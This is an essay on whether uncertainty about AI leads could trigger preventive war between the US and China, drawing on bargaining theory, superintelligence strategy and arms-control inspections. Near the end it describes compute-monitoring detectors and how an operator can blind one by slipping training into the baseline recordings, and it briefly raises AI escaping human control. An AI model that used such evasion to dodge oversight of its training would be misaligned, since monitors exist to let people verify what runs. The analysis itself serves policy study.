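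Outsiders learned even less from the case of 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms and did not describe their methods. The companies had told the US government first. The Record reported that month, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

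Other governments now know that a weakness exists but not where it is. The companies wrote that it poses no immediate threat to the public and does not affect the newer American standards meant to resist quantum computers. A suspicious rival might expect the companies to say this whether or not it was true. The rival can switch to the newer standards, but it can't tell from the statement how much of its older traffic is at risk. Its one clue about the size of the lead is that two companies made such discoveries independently, so a third with models of similar strength might be able to as well.

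### How fast a rival is improving

The gap between American and Chinese models seemed to change quickly in 2026, which would make a snapshot of today's models less useful. After Kimi K3, many observers thought the gap had almost gone. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newer model had reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days on one index, but trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on another.

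Computing power gives the earliest warning of a rival's lead. A data center building at Horinger takes about two years to go from first shell work to full operation, so Epoch AI can project the site's capacity into 2028 (141,000 H100-equivalents) from the one building now under construction. Chip factories also expand slowly. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

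Better algorithms give no such warning. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, its data centres become twice as useful, but satellite images don't show the change and only a few researchers may know about it.

Chinese models are only months behind American ones, even though China has far less computing power. This could be due to good algorithms, distillation, rented chips, or American companies holding back their best models. Test scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because a company with better algorithms might overtake the leader, while one that relies on distillation will struggle to get past the model it is copying.

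A lag measured in months can also stay the same while the difference in ability grows. In CAISI's figures, the American frontier gained about 460 points in the eight months that separated it from DeepSeek's model. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed at eight months, the gap would be about 920 points, and the leader's odds of solving a task would be about 200 times the follower's instead of 14 times.

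### What a lead is worth in war

Even if a government knew its rival's chips, secret models and rate of progress exactly, it would still have to work out how much these factors changed the chance of winning a war.

There is little public evidence on how well a rival's AI lead can be measured. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, assesses the danger from China's advanced AI. According to Huxiu's Chinese summary, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the report puts China three to 12 months behind the United States and finds that Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and the planning of operations, but that their energy use and slow responses have kept the military from deploying them widely. The summary presents this as military AI close to the American frontier, but the evidence it gives is benchmark scores for tasks such as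 fixing software. Those benchmarks don't test whether a model can plan an air campaign, although one that fixes software well may also be good at that.

Hacking tests come closer to military use, but they still leave out most of what an enemy would do. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way in that its designers had deliberately included. An army would want to know how often such an attack would succeed against a monitored network, and what it would gain from a successful one.

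The owner of an AI system knows much more than its rival does, but not everything:

| | What an outsider can observe | What the owner also knows | What nobody knows yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Buildings, cooling units, trade records | Installed and rented chips, and their use | How much better algorithms will get out of the same chips |
| Models | Test scores of released models | Test scores of unreleased ones | Abilities that nobody has thought to test |
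| Improvement | Release dates, construction | Training runs and new methods | Whether the next method will work |
| Value in war | Purchases, some exercises | Secret deployments and plans | How well it works against an enemy that adapts |

The third column lists private information, which its owner could in principle reveal, and the last column lists what neither side knows. For example, the Americans know which cryptography is weak, but they can't know how soon a rival will replace it, or whether the messages they could read before then would matter in a war. In the two-period example, the states might both agree that one of them is eight months ahead and still not know whether that state's later chance of winning is 0.3 or 0.9.

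Missiles and nuclear material are easier to assess than AI because counting them comes closer to measuring their military effect. In 1961 an analyst who knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and roughly what their warheads could do, knew a lot about the damage they could cause, even without knowing how many would work. American intelligence could estimate how soon Iran would have enough enriched uranium for a bomb, because physicists know how much a bomb requires. But nobody knows how many AI chips it would take to disable an enemy's command network, or whether any number would be enough.

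Uranium also stays where its owner puts it. It can go missing from the record, as it may have in Iran, but the same kilogram can't be used in two bombs. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy onto every suitable chip it controls. A better model can also replace an older one on the same machines in a day, whereas an air force that wants twice as many missiles has to build them.

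## Whether a misjudged AI lead could start a war

If a rival's strength could grow that quickly, and outsiders might learn of it only afterwards, a government could decide not to wait. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state trying to dominate others through AI endangers them whether it succeeds or loses control of what it has built. They therefore expect its rivals to sabotage the project, or at least to threaten to. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think that it already exists. (Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief.)

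They hope the threat will keep the peace, because a state that expects sabotage has little reason to race for dominance. But a government that misjudges its rival's lead may carry out the threat, and the rival may hit back. The argument that this could lead to war has five premises:

1. Leaders come to believe that AI may give a rival a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.
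2. They can't tell how close the rival is to it.
3. They expect an attack to stop the rival or delay it for long enough to matter.
4. Attacking looks better to them than waiting, even though the rival has nuclear weapons.
5. They see no deal that both sides could trust.

### Whether leaders think AI could be decisive

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the quickest way to gain such an advantage is to have AI do AI research. Suppose a system does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and its owner runs 10,000 copies. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of development would take one year. A state that automated its research seven months before its rival would make as much progress in that time as previously took almost six years.

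They describe two military results. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also stop its rivals from retaliating with nuclear weapons, perhaps by locating their submarines or shooting down all their missiles.

James Fearon, whose 1995 article underlies much of the bargaining theory of war, doubts that AI could provide a strategic monopoly. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Fearon intends his argument to apply more broadly, from today's systems to superintelligence.

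To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand, so Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligent planner could reliably estimate its odds of success. The defender could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and choose between plans by tossing a coin. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means.

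Economic growth would not solve the attacker's problem. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed without making it safe, and that the target might respond with dangerous changes to its own nuclear forces. He also allows that a state might gain a large conventional advantage, at least for a while, if its AI could disable an enemy's military communications while protecting its own. Dominance below the nuclear level is therefore harder to rule out than a strategic monopoly. But a nuclear state that was losing could still raise the risk of nuclear war if it cared enough about the stakes.

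If Fearon is right, a war to stop a rival from becoming all-powerful would be a mistaken preventive war even if the attacker had judged the rival's technical progress correctly. Leaders who disagree with him could still start one. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same volume, argues that the risk of war depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. He and David Frelinger later warned in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) that expecting an overwhelming and lasting advantage for the first state to reach AGI drives an all-out race, which is itself dangerous.

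Several of President Trump's statements sound like the first premise. On 13 September 2026 he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he worried about losing America's edge over China. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reports that in early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep the United States in the lead. In December he called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world, according to *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026) on the Russian site Life.ru.

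These remarks show that he thinks the lead matters a great deal, but they don't show that he expects it to disarm China. A president who cared only about industry and exports could have said nearly all of this. His use of the term "super intelligence" is even weaker evidence, because the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order in September that replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term in official use.

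The remarks may matter more for how Chinese leaders interpret them. Mueller advises a state that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. He adds that the American government has less influence on these perceptions than companies do, and companies have strong incentives to make big claims to attract investors.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers whether China would sabotage an American superintelligence project. Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect to lose its government or its place as a great power if the United States developed superintelligence and nobody else had anything similar. He also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics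 are wrong, China may not see the danger in time to attack.

### Whether they can tell how close a rival is

Unreleased models, secret methods and untested military uses make a rival's AI lead hard to judge, but governments can spy. Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely and doubts that American companies' security is good enough to prevent it. In their chapter of the 2025 volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect breakthroughs to be fairly visible anyway, because companies make money by announcing them.

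Both points concern what a model can do today. A spy who copied every file in an American laboratory would still not know what the next model could do in a war, and neither would the laboratory's researchers. Publicity may also come late. For example, American companies had already found the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026.

Uncertainty can push leaders to attack or hold them back. A government that expects to notice a power shift too late may want to act early, but it may also reason that the danger is probably exaggerated or that it will learn more by waiting. Vaynman and Volpe apply similar reasoning to the leading state, which would have less reason to try anything drastic because it would not know how large its lead was or how long it would last.

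Secret testing of AI models could provoke an attack. In the two-period example, both states initially put the chance of a large power shift at 40%. They stay at peace if neither knows how large the shift will be, but the declining state attacks if only its rival knows. A government might therefore attack once it realised that the AI leader had secretly tested a new model, even if it had learned nothing else about the model.

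In Delaney's analysis, a very fast AI take-off would catch China by surprise, while a very slow one would never give the United States a decisive advantage. If the take-off lasted months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. But a government can't know in advance how fast a take-off will be, and if it prepares for the fastest, it may attack before there is much evidence of one.

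### What an attack could achieve

An attack could be anything from hacking to missile strikes. Mueller lists possible targets including data centres, power supplies, chip factories, the models themselves and the people who build them. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

A few very large sites hold much of the world's AI computing power, so an attack on them could set a rival back. But it would not erase what researchers know, and copies of a trained model could survive elsewhere. A state could also protect its work by spreading it over many sites or moving it underground, although Delaney points out that this would take time and money and might let the attacker catch up. Mueller thinks the size and variety of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively.

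The attack would therefore probably delay the danger rather than end it. In the earlier illustration of a state watching a weapons programme, a strike loses the state 12, and the rival has a 20% chance of success each year. Delaying the programme by one year would be worth about 0.8 to the attacker, and delaying it by two years about 1.5, so both gains are far too small to justify the strike.

That state was not building the weapon itself, but in an AI race the attacker has its own programme and can keep working on it while the rival repairs the damage. If a delay let the attacker catch up permanently, and so removed the danger altogether, the same strike would be worth up to 15.8. The American lead averages about seven months on Epoch AI's index, so an interruption of less than a year might be enough.

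The victim could retaliate against the attacker's own data centres, but this might not deter a state that was losing the AI race. Mueller compares the exchange to a chess player giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen. If each state lost a year of progress, however, the gap between them would stay the same and they would also be in conflict.

### Whether attacking a nuclear power looks better than waiting

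A calculation shows what a leader would have to believe to favor an attack. Let q be the chance that the rival, if left alone, gains a decisive advantage and uses it. Let n be the chance that an attack leads to nuclear war, and let s be the chance that the attack removes the danger if it doesn't lead to nuclear war. Suppose the leader thinks domination by the rival and nuclear war would be equally bad and ignores all smaller losses.

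Waiting ends in disaster with probability q. Attacking ends in disaster with probability n + (1 − n)(1 − s)q, since a failed attack leaves the original danger in place. Attacking therefore looks better when

q > n ÷ [1 − (1 − n)(1 − s)]

The table gives the smallest q at which the leader would attack.

| Chance that an attack leads to nuclear war (n) | If the attack would certainly work | If it would work half the time | If it would work one time in five |
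|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 21% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 36% |
| 30% | 30% | 46% | 68% |

These thresholds double if the leader thinks domination is only half as bad as nuclear war. Fearon's argument affects q. If nuclear weapons would still protect a state after its rival had AGI, q is small and waiting is better in nearly every case.

A modest error can still change the decision. Suppose n is 10%, an attack would work half the time, and the evidence supports a q of 10%. The leader should wait, but will attack if advisers convince them that q is 25%.

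Missile strikes on American soil would carry a high risk of nuclear war. Delaney notes that China seems to have no long-range missile that the United States could recognise as non-nuclear at launch, so even a conventional strike might look like the start of a nuclear one. Covert sabotage is much less likely to escalate, but also less likely to work. In the table, an attack with a 20% chance of working and a 5% risk of nuclear war needs about the same q as one with a 50% chance of working and a risk of about 12%.

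Cheap, deniable attacks are also harder to deter. A state with almost nothing to lose from an attack has little reason to hold back, even if the chance of success is tiny. It may also expect to hide its role and escape retaliation. Mueller adds that an attack small enough to hide will probably do limited damage. A war over AI is therefore more likely to grow out of sabotage than to begin with a bombardment. If the first attacks are small, the two governments may have time to negotiate, but each may also misread how far the other is prepared to go.

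China would have other reasons to wait. It might expect to catch up by copying American methods, in which case sabotage would slow the research it hoped to copy. It might also never see a clear moment to strike, because the United States could expand its computing power a little at a time. Delaney estimates a 60% chance that attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, assuming China expected to lose its independence or its status as a great power.

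Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more can win even with the weaker army. A frightened state is therefore dangerous, but it also has a reason to wait, because it could still compete this way after its rival had developed AGI.

A game in which players represent governments and companies in an AI race provides some evidence that people find attack attractive. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that see themselves as falling behind sometimes use military force to keep the leader from deploying a transformative system. The game's developers say this concern has been growing over time. But players don't face the real consequences of starting a war, and the game assumes much of the first premise because it is about AI powerful enough to transform the world.

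### Attacks to keep a monopoly

The leading state could also start the war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied factors that influence preventive war to three scenarios involving AGI. They judged war unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely to be started to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same finding.

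One possible reason for this difference, based on bargaining models, is that a state with a monopoly attacks from a position of strength. In the two-period example, suppose a state with AGI would win a war today with probability 0.9, but its chance will fall to 0.5 once its rival catches up. It expects 1.7 from attacking and 1.6 from peace, so it attacks. Now suppose the two states are equal today, and one will fall to 0.1 when the other gets AGI, which is an equally large shift. To keep the peace, the declining state has to give its rival 0.1 of today's prize, because the rival could get 0.9 by fighting at once and expects only 0.8 in period 2. The declining state then gets 0.9 today and 0.2 in period 2, for a total of 1.1. It expects only 0.9 from attacking, so it waits.

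In a two-period model, a lasting disadvantage has little time to add up. Bas and Coe's condition counts losses in all later periods, and under it either state might attack. With the values used earlier, the state with the monopoly attacks if its rival's yearly chance of success is above about 5%. The state that fears being left behind attacks only if that chance is above about 16%, even if the rival's lead would be permanent.

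A government with a monopoly on AGI could start a war without believing that its rival was very close to building AGI too. If it estimated the rival's yearly chance of success at 10% when the true figure was 2%, it would start an unnecessary war. The United States could make this mistake about China, much as American officials overestimated Soviet missile production in the 1950s. At least one American analyst has already argued that Washington should consider strikes on Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to reaching AGI first.

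The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which suggests that a country with a lead in AI might not start a war to keep it. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then, but China does now. As long as China's weapons survive, a monopoly on AGI would make an American attack safer only to the extent that AI could protect American cities.

Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, concludes from Burdette and Demelash's work that if belief in powerful AI makes preventive war more likely, researchers could increase the danger by explaining to officials how powerful AI might become. Keeping officials ignorant is also risky, because they might panic when the evidence became impossible to ignore.

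### Why a deal might be out of reach

A promise not to abuse a decisive advantage is an extreme case of the commitment problem. When a state breaks its word, other countries normally punish it by withdrawing trade or joining its enemies. By definition, they could not punish a state with a decisive advantage effectively.

Delaney suggests that the United States could build the promise into its AI systems by training them to refuse to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build a system without this rule. He doubts that the United States would want to constrain itself so tightly. China would also have to believe that the rule worked and that nobody had secretly trained a model without it.

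He also offers a more hopeful argument. A decisive advantage would let the United States get its way, but doing so might still require sacrifices. If crushing China meant losing trade, diverting resources from a booming economy or risking a few American cities, the United States might prefer to leave China alone. Peace would then depend on American interests rather than an American promise, though Chinese leaders would be risking their survival on their estimate of those interests.

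The United States also has more to offer than the rising state in the two-period example, which is still too weak to compensate its rival. The United States is already rich and powerful, and could give China advanced chips or access to new models in exchange for restraint. This would resemble the old European custom of compensation, since China would gain some of the same source of power. That is also why an American government that feared China would be reluctant to agree.

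Inspectors would have trouble enforcing limits on both sides. Vaynman and Volpe say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and are spread through much of the economy. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's conventional forces, but to check what an AI model is for, they might have to see its code, its training data and where the army uses it, which could reveal military and commercial secrets.

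Political objections may rule out some agreements before inspections become an issue. *Trump: Globalists Will Never Control 'Super Intelligence'* (Clark, 2026) reports that Trump, in a September speech at the United Nations, rejected "globalist" control of the technology. That objection would not necessarily apply to a bilateral deal with China.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) uses a series of games between the United States and China to study when cooperation is possible. In the simplest game, both economies grow fastest if the two states cooperate, but each state does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose each state gets 3 if neither commits sabotage and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Each state then gets 1 more by committing sabotage, whatever its rival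 does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3.

Root finds that the incentives to compete get worse when the game includes powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of striking first. The result for repeated rounds is consistent with Tingley's experiment, in which players fought more when they were more likely to meet again.

Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when competition also creates growing risks for both states, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. Suppose, in the example, that each state's sabotage adds to a shared danger and so leaves both states 1.5 worse off. Sabotage now leaves a state 0.5 worse off overall whatever its rival does, so neither commits it. This result depends on both governments taking the danger seriously, because if only one does, the other still gains from sabotage.

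### How likely the whole chain is

Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China expects to be disempowered, a 60% chance that it then delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, stops the United States from developing superintelligence alone.

Multiplying the same figures gives a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. This isn't the chance of war, because the attacks might go no further than hacking, and the United States might simply continue its work in better-protected data centres. The figures are one researcher's judgements, and they don't separate cases in which China is right to be afraid from those in which it has misread the evidence.

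The probability that all five premises hold is very sensitive to how likely each one is. If each premise had an even chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold about 3% of the time. At 80% each, they would all hold about a third of the time, making the estimated risk about ten times as high. Burdette and Demelash's ranking of the two motives for war may be more useful than any single number because it doesn't require so much precision.

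### How well the models fit AI

Each of the main kinds of uncertainty in the formal models has a counterpart in AI, but none of the models fits it closely.

| Feature of AI progress | Closest model | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can keep training runs and models secret | A hidden investment (Debs and Monteiro) | They build AI to make money, even if their government wants no weapons |
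| Nobody knows when AI will automate AI research | An unknown arrival date (Bas and Coe) | Abilities may improve gradually, with no single arrival |
| Nobody knows what a lead is worth in battle | A shift of unknown size (the two-period example) | Rivals may copy the leader, so the shift may not last |

In Debs and Monteiro's game, a state has no reason to arm if the cost, k, is at least as large as its expected gain, (1 − p)E, where p is the chance of detection and E is the gain if it arms undetected. A profitable data centre has a negative k, because it earns more than it costs. Deterring a state from building one would therefore require a chance of detection above 100%, which is impossible. Closer monitoring alone would not deter a rival from building AI, although it might still deter a purely military project that earned nothing.

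The same problem makes detection less informative. A secret enrichment plant is strong evidence that a state wants the option of a bomb, but any large technology company would build a new data centre. An anxious government could see everything its rival was doing and still not know whether any of it was military.

Bas and Coe's staged model fits the possibility that research will suddenly accelerate once AI can do it without people. A government might then worry that its rival had reached the last stage before a breakthrough, as it would with a nuclear programme. But a nuclear programme either has a working bomb or doesn't, while superintelligence, as Delaney points out, has no exact threshold. The gap between the two sides is what matters. Companies also keep releasing new models, so rivals don't go years without new information, although they still have to guess what the companies have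 held back.

Gradual AI progress could still lead to war, since Krainin showed that a slow shift in power can cause one if it goes on for long enough. But gradual progress makes it harder for a government to decide when to attack. Because it could tolerate each new model on its own, it might wait too long, or it might attack in response to an unremarkable one.

Copying weakens the motive for war more clearly. Under Bas and Coe's condition, a state that would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 can be justified in attacking if the drop is permanent. If it would catch up after a year, it would not attack even if it were certain that its rival would get AGI next year, provided that the rival didn't start a war during its year ahead. Overestimating how long a lead will last can therefore be as serious a mistake as overestimating its size.

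The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. China's government may roughly fit this assumption, but several private companies lead American AI development. An attack that stopped one might not stop the others. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control or effectively use AGI built by a private company. They would then have less reason to fear American domination.

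States might have more reason to fear that nobody would control an advanced AI system than that a rival would. In the bargaining models, one state gains what the other loses through a power shift, but an AI system that escaped human control could harm both. Hendrycks and colleagues count this risk as a separate reason for sabotage, and it could lead a state to attack even a rival whose promises it trusted. Unlike the rising state in the models, a leading state that shared this fear would have its own reason to slow down.

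## Whether more transparency would prevent such wars

In all these cases, governments had to guess at a rival's strength, progress or plans, so more transparency is an obvious remedy. Whether it would prevent war depends on what a government is unsure about and what it could do once it knew.

### When knowing more helps

Suppose two states are unsure how large a coming power shift will be, and a body they both trust publishes its size. In the two-period example, this helps only if the states would otherwise have fought. If they would have stayed at peace, learning that the shift is large can lead them to war.

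Publishing the date of an expected power shift can make war more likely. A state that would have left a rival's slow weapons programme alone may attack once it knows that the weapon will be ready next year. If the state would otherwise have attacked at once, learning the date only leads it to wait. The two sides could still avoid war if they used the delay to make a deal, though Bas and Coe found that better monitoring can also help a rival finish its bomb.

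Transparency works best against secret arming. In Debs and Monteiro's game, the target gives up secret arming once detection is likely enough. Transparency helps less with power shifts that nobody chose, because inspections cannot stop an economy from growing or undo a scientific discovery.

| What a state is unsure about | Disclosure can prevent war by showing | Disclosure can cause war by showing |
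|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift | That it is too small to fight over | That it is large and nobody can stop it |
| Date of the shift | That it is many years away | That it is about to happen |
| Whether a rival is arming | That secret arming would probably fail | That the rival is unarmed and easy to attack |
| A rival's aims | That a concession would satisfy it | That no concession would |

### Why a state might refuse inspectors who would clear it

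A state that isn't arming may refuse inspections even if proving this could help it avoid a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also see things like where the guards stand and how empty the warehouses are. The state that sent them could use this knowledge in a war.

In their model, a target can arm in secret, and a watching state can respond with war or with arms of its own. A deal has to meet two requirements. It must be transparent enough that the target gains nothing by cheating, which means that

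δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance in each period of detecting an attempt to arm, and λ is the chance in each period that the attempt succeeds. The cost of the attempt is k, and δ is the discount factor. G is how much more the target would get once armed than if the watching state caught and punished it, and S is what the two states save by keeping the deal. The left-hand side is the reward a cheating target can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is its temptation to cheat.

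The deal must also be secure for the target. If monitoring reveals too much, the watching state will prefer an attack to the deal.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. The states divide a prize of 1 in each period, and the discount factor is 0.9, so all the periods together are worth 10. A war now would be worth 5 to the watching state and 3 to the target. By giving up 0.1 a period, the target can get a 30% chance of arming. Once it is armed, war would be worth 7 to it. Without inspections, the watching state's spies would detect only 20% of attempts to arm. A deal is possible only if at least 35% would be detected, so the watching state attacks.

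Inspections make detection more likely, but they also make a war better for the watching state and worse for the target by the same amount.

| Value that moves to the watching state for each 10 points of extra detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Highest detection that is safe for the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 100% | Deal |
| 0.1 | 39% | 100% | Deal |
| 0.2 | 46% | 66% | Deal |
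| 0.3 | 62% | 50% | War |

In the last row, inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would expose the target to attack, and safe inspections would miss too much, so the states fight even though peace would save them 2.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, as in the first row, some deal would always be possible, however large the effect of arming and even if monitoring were imperfect. This adds a step to Debs and Monteiro's argument, because secret arming can then lead to war only if something stops the target from allowing inspections. In this model, the obstacle is that the inspecting state can't promise not to exploit what it sees.

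### What inspectors could have seen in Iraq

Coe and Vaynman's main case is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. While inspectors searched for weapons there, the United States was also trying to help Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

The places inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam to show them. His palaces were big enough to hide a weapons programme, but he lived in them. The office responsible for concealing Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took his refusals as evidence that he had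 weapons.

Lake offers a competing explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might be armed. Coe and Vaynman rely on research by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for that view and a good deal against it. They also disagree with Debs and Monteiro about whether inspectors could ever have proved that Iraq had no programme. An American-led team did prove it after the invasion, at modest expense and during an insurgency, though it was helped by working in an occupied country.

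Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that Iraq would otherwise have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and that there would have been no war. They themselves report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to resist inspections. Washington might also have disliked a deal that made Saddam safer.

Limits on weapons are easier to monitor when the weapons are slow to build and hard to hide. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed its military weakness, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

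In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles. American negotiators had dropped their demand for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Instead, a sensor at a factory gate would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Inspectors could miss some violations, but both sides judged the arrangement adequate and safe.

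### Whether a faster and more visible AI race would be safer

In the case of AI, the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before AGI. In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she expects this period to last 15 to 30 years, during which states may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She would rather shorten it, provided rivals can follow progress through published tests, the scale of training and similar signs.

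Kreps also hopes that AGI itself would make crises safer. Governments could run their own simulations of a crisis, using shared rules for inputs and tests, and so come closer to agreeing on how it might escalate. This would help two governments that read the same evidence differently. But most of this help would come after AGI arrived, when the period she worries about would be over.

In the same volume, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that the speed of AI development is itself the danger. By 2025, companies that used to hold a model back for months before release were giving outside testers days or weeks. He points out that the nuclear powers had years to develop stable deterrence, while an AI lead can change within weeks. He expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress in mathematics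 during 2026 looks closer to his timetable than to hers.

The example of the watched weapons programme supports Brundage's point. The watching state leaves the programme alone if the weapon has a 5% chance of arriving each year, but strikes at once if the chance is 20%. A faster race shortens the ambiguous period and makes each year of it more dangerous.

Kreps could reply that a race in which progress is visible is different from one that is only fast, but competition gives companies and governments reasons to hide their progress. She accepts that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it discloses its work and its rival does not. The arguments over Kimi K3 also showed that test scores don't settle how useful a model would be in war.

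### Making military AI look different

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect cooperation between states. They later placed AI in a "dead zone", which corresponds to the last row of the table on inspections, where monitoring thorough enough to deter cheating would reveal too much.

In their chapter of the 2025 volume, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that policy could make military and civilian technology easier to tell apart. The United States and the Soviet Union at first deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. Later their militaries put the missiles in remote underground silos to protect them from attack, while the civilian agencies kept their rockets above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, though nobody did it for the sake of arms control.

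Governments could likewise require military AI to run on separate chips and isolated networks, carry a digital mark, or reach decisions in ways people can check. Vaynman and Volpe propose that a small "cartel" of leading states and companies set these standards and deny military AI to outsiders who ignore them. Companies might join to keep their customers. For example, the American chemical industry supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

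Inspections might work well for drones and missiles, where the AI is part of a weapon that inspectors can examine. They would be less useful for a general model in a civilian data centre, which an army could start using without any visible sign.

Vaynman and Volpe also say that the temptation to cheat would be too strong unless three conditions held: no state could keep a secret lead for long, no state could gain much by cheating, and the rules could not expose companies' secrets. Leaders who feared that a rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage would not believe that the first two held. The cartel is therefore most likely to form when the danger of preventive war is already low.

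### What monitors of AI computing can do

A limit on computing power may be easier to check than a limit on military use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) reports that researchers have begun to treat the verification of AI agreements as a separate field, and proposes a way to collect raw evidence of how a group of AI chips is used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that some monitoring tools already work in commercial cloud services, while others need changes to chips that would take years. Electricity meters roughly show how much computing a site does, and infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres.

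*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes how an inspector can use a sensor around a chip's power cable to check an operator's claim about what the chip is doing, such as answering users' questions. The sensor's software is trained to recognize permitted work and raises an alarm at anything else, so the inspector doesn't have to predict how a cheat would disguise forbidden training.

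Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training among permitted work, and the system detected all of them, typically within three seconds. Earlier systems instead learned from examples of forbidden training and could be about 97% accurate, but one detected only 43% of the training when it was disguised in a way the system had not learned.

The new method is vulnerable to tampering because the inspector first has to record the permitted work. If the operator secretly includes training in that work, and it makes up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the system can completely miss some later training without any sign that something is wrong.

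Kimpson also tested only one chip, running a small model, against an operator who did not adapt to the detector. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip at a 100,000-chip site produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get about three a second. They would have to combine the signals, and nobody has shown that this works at full scale.

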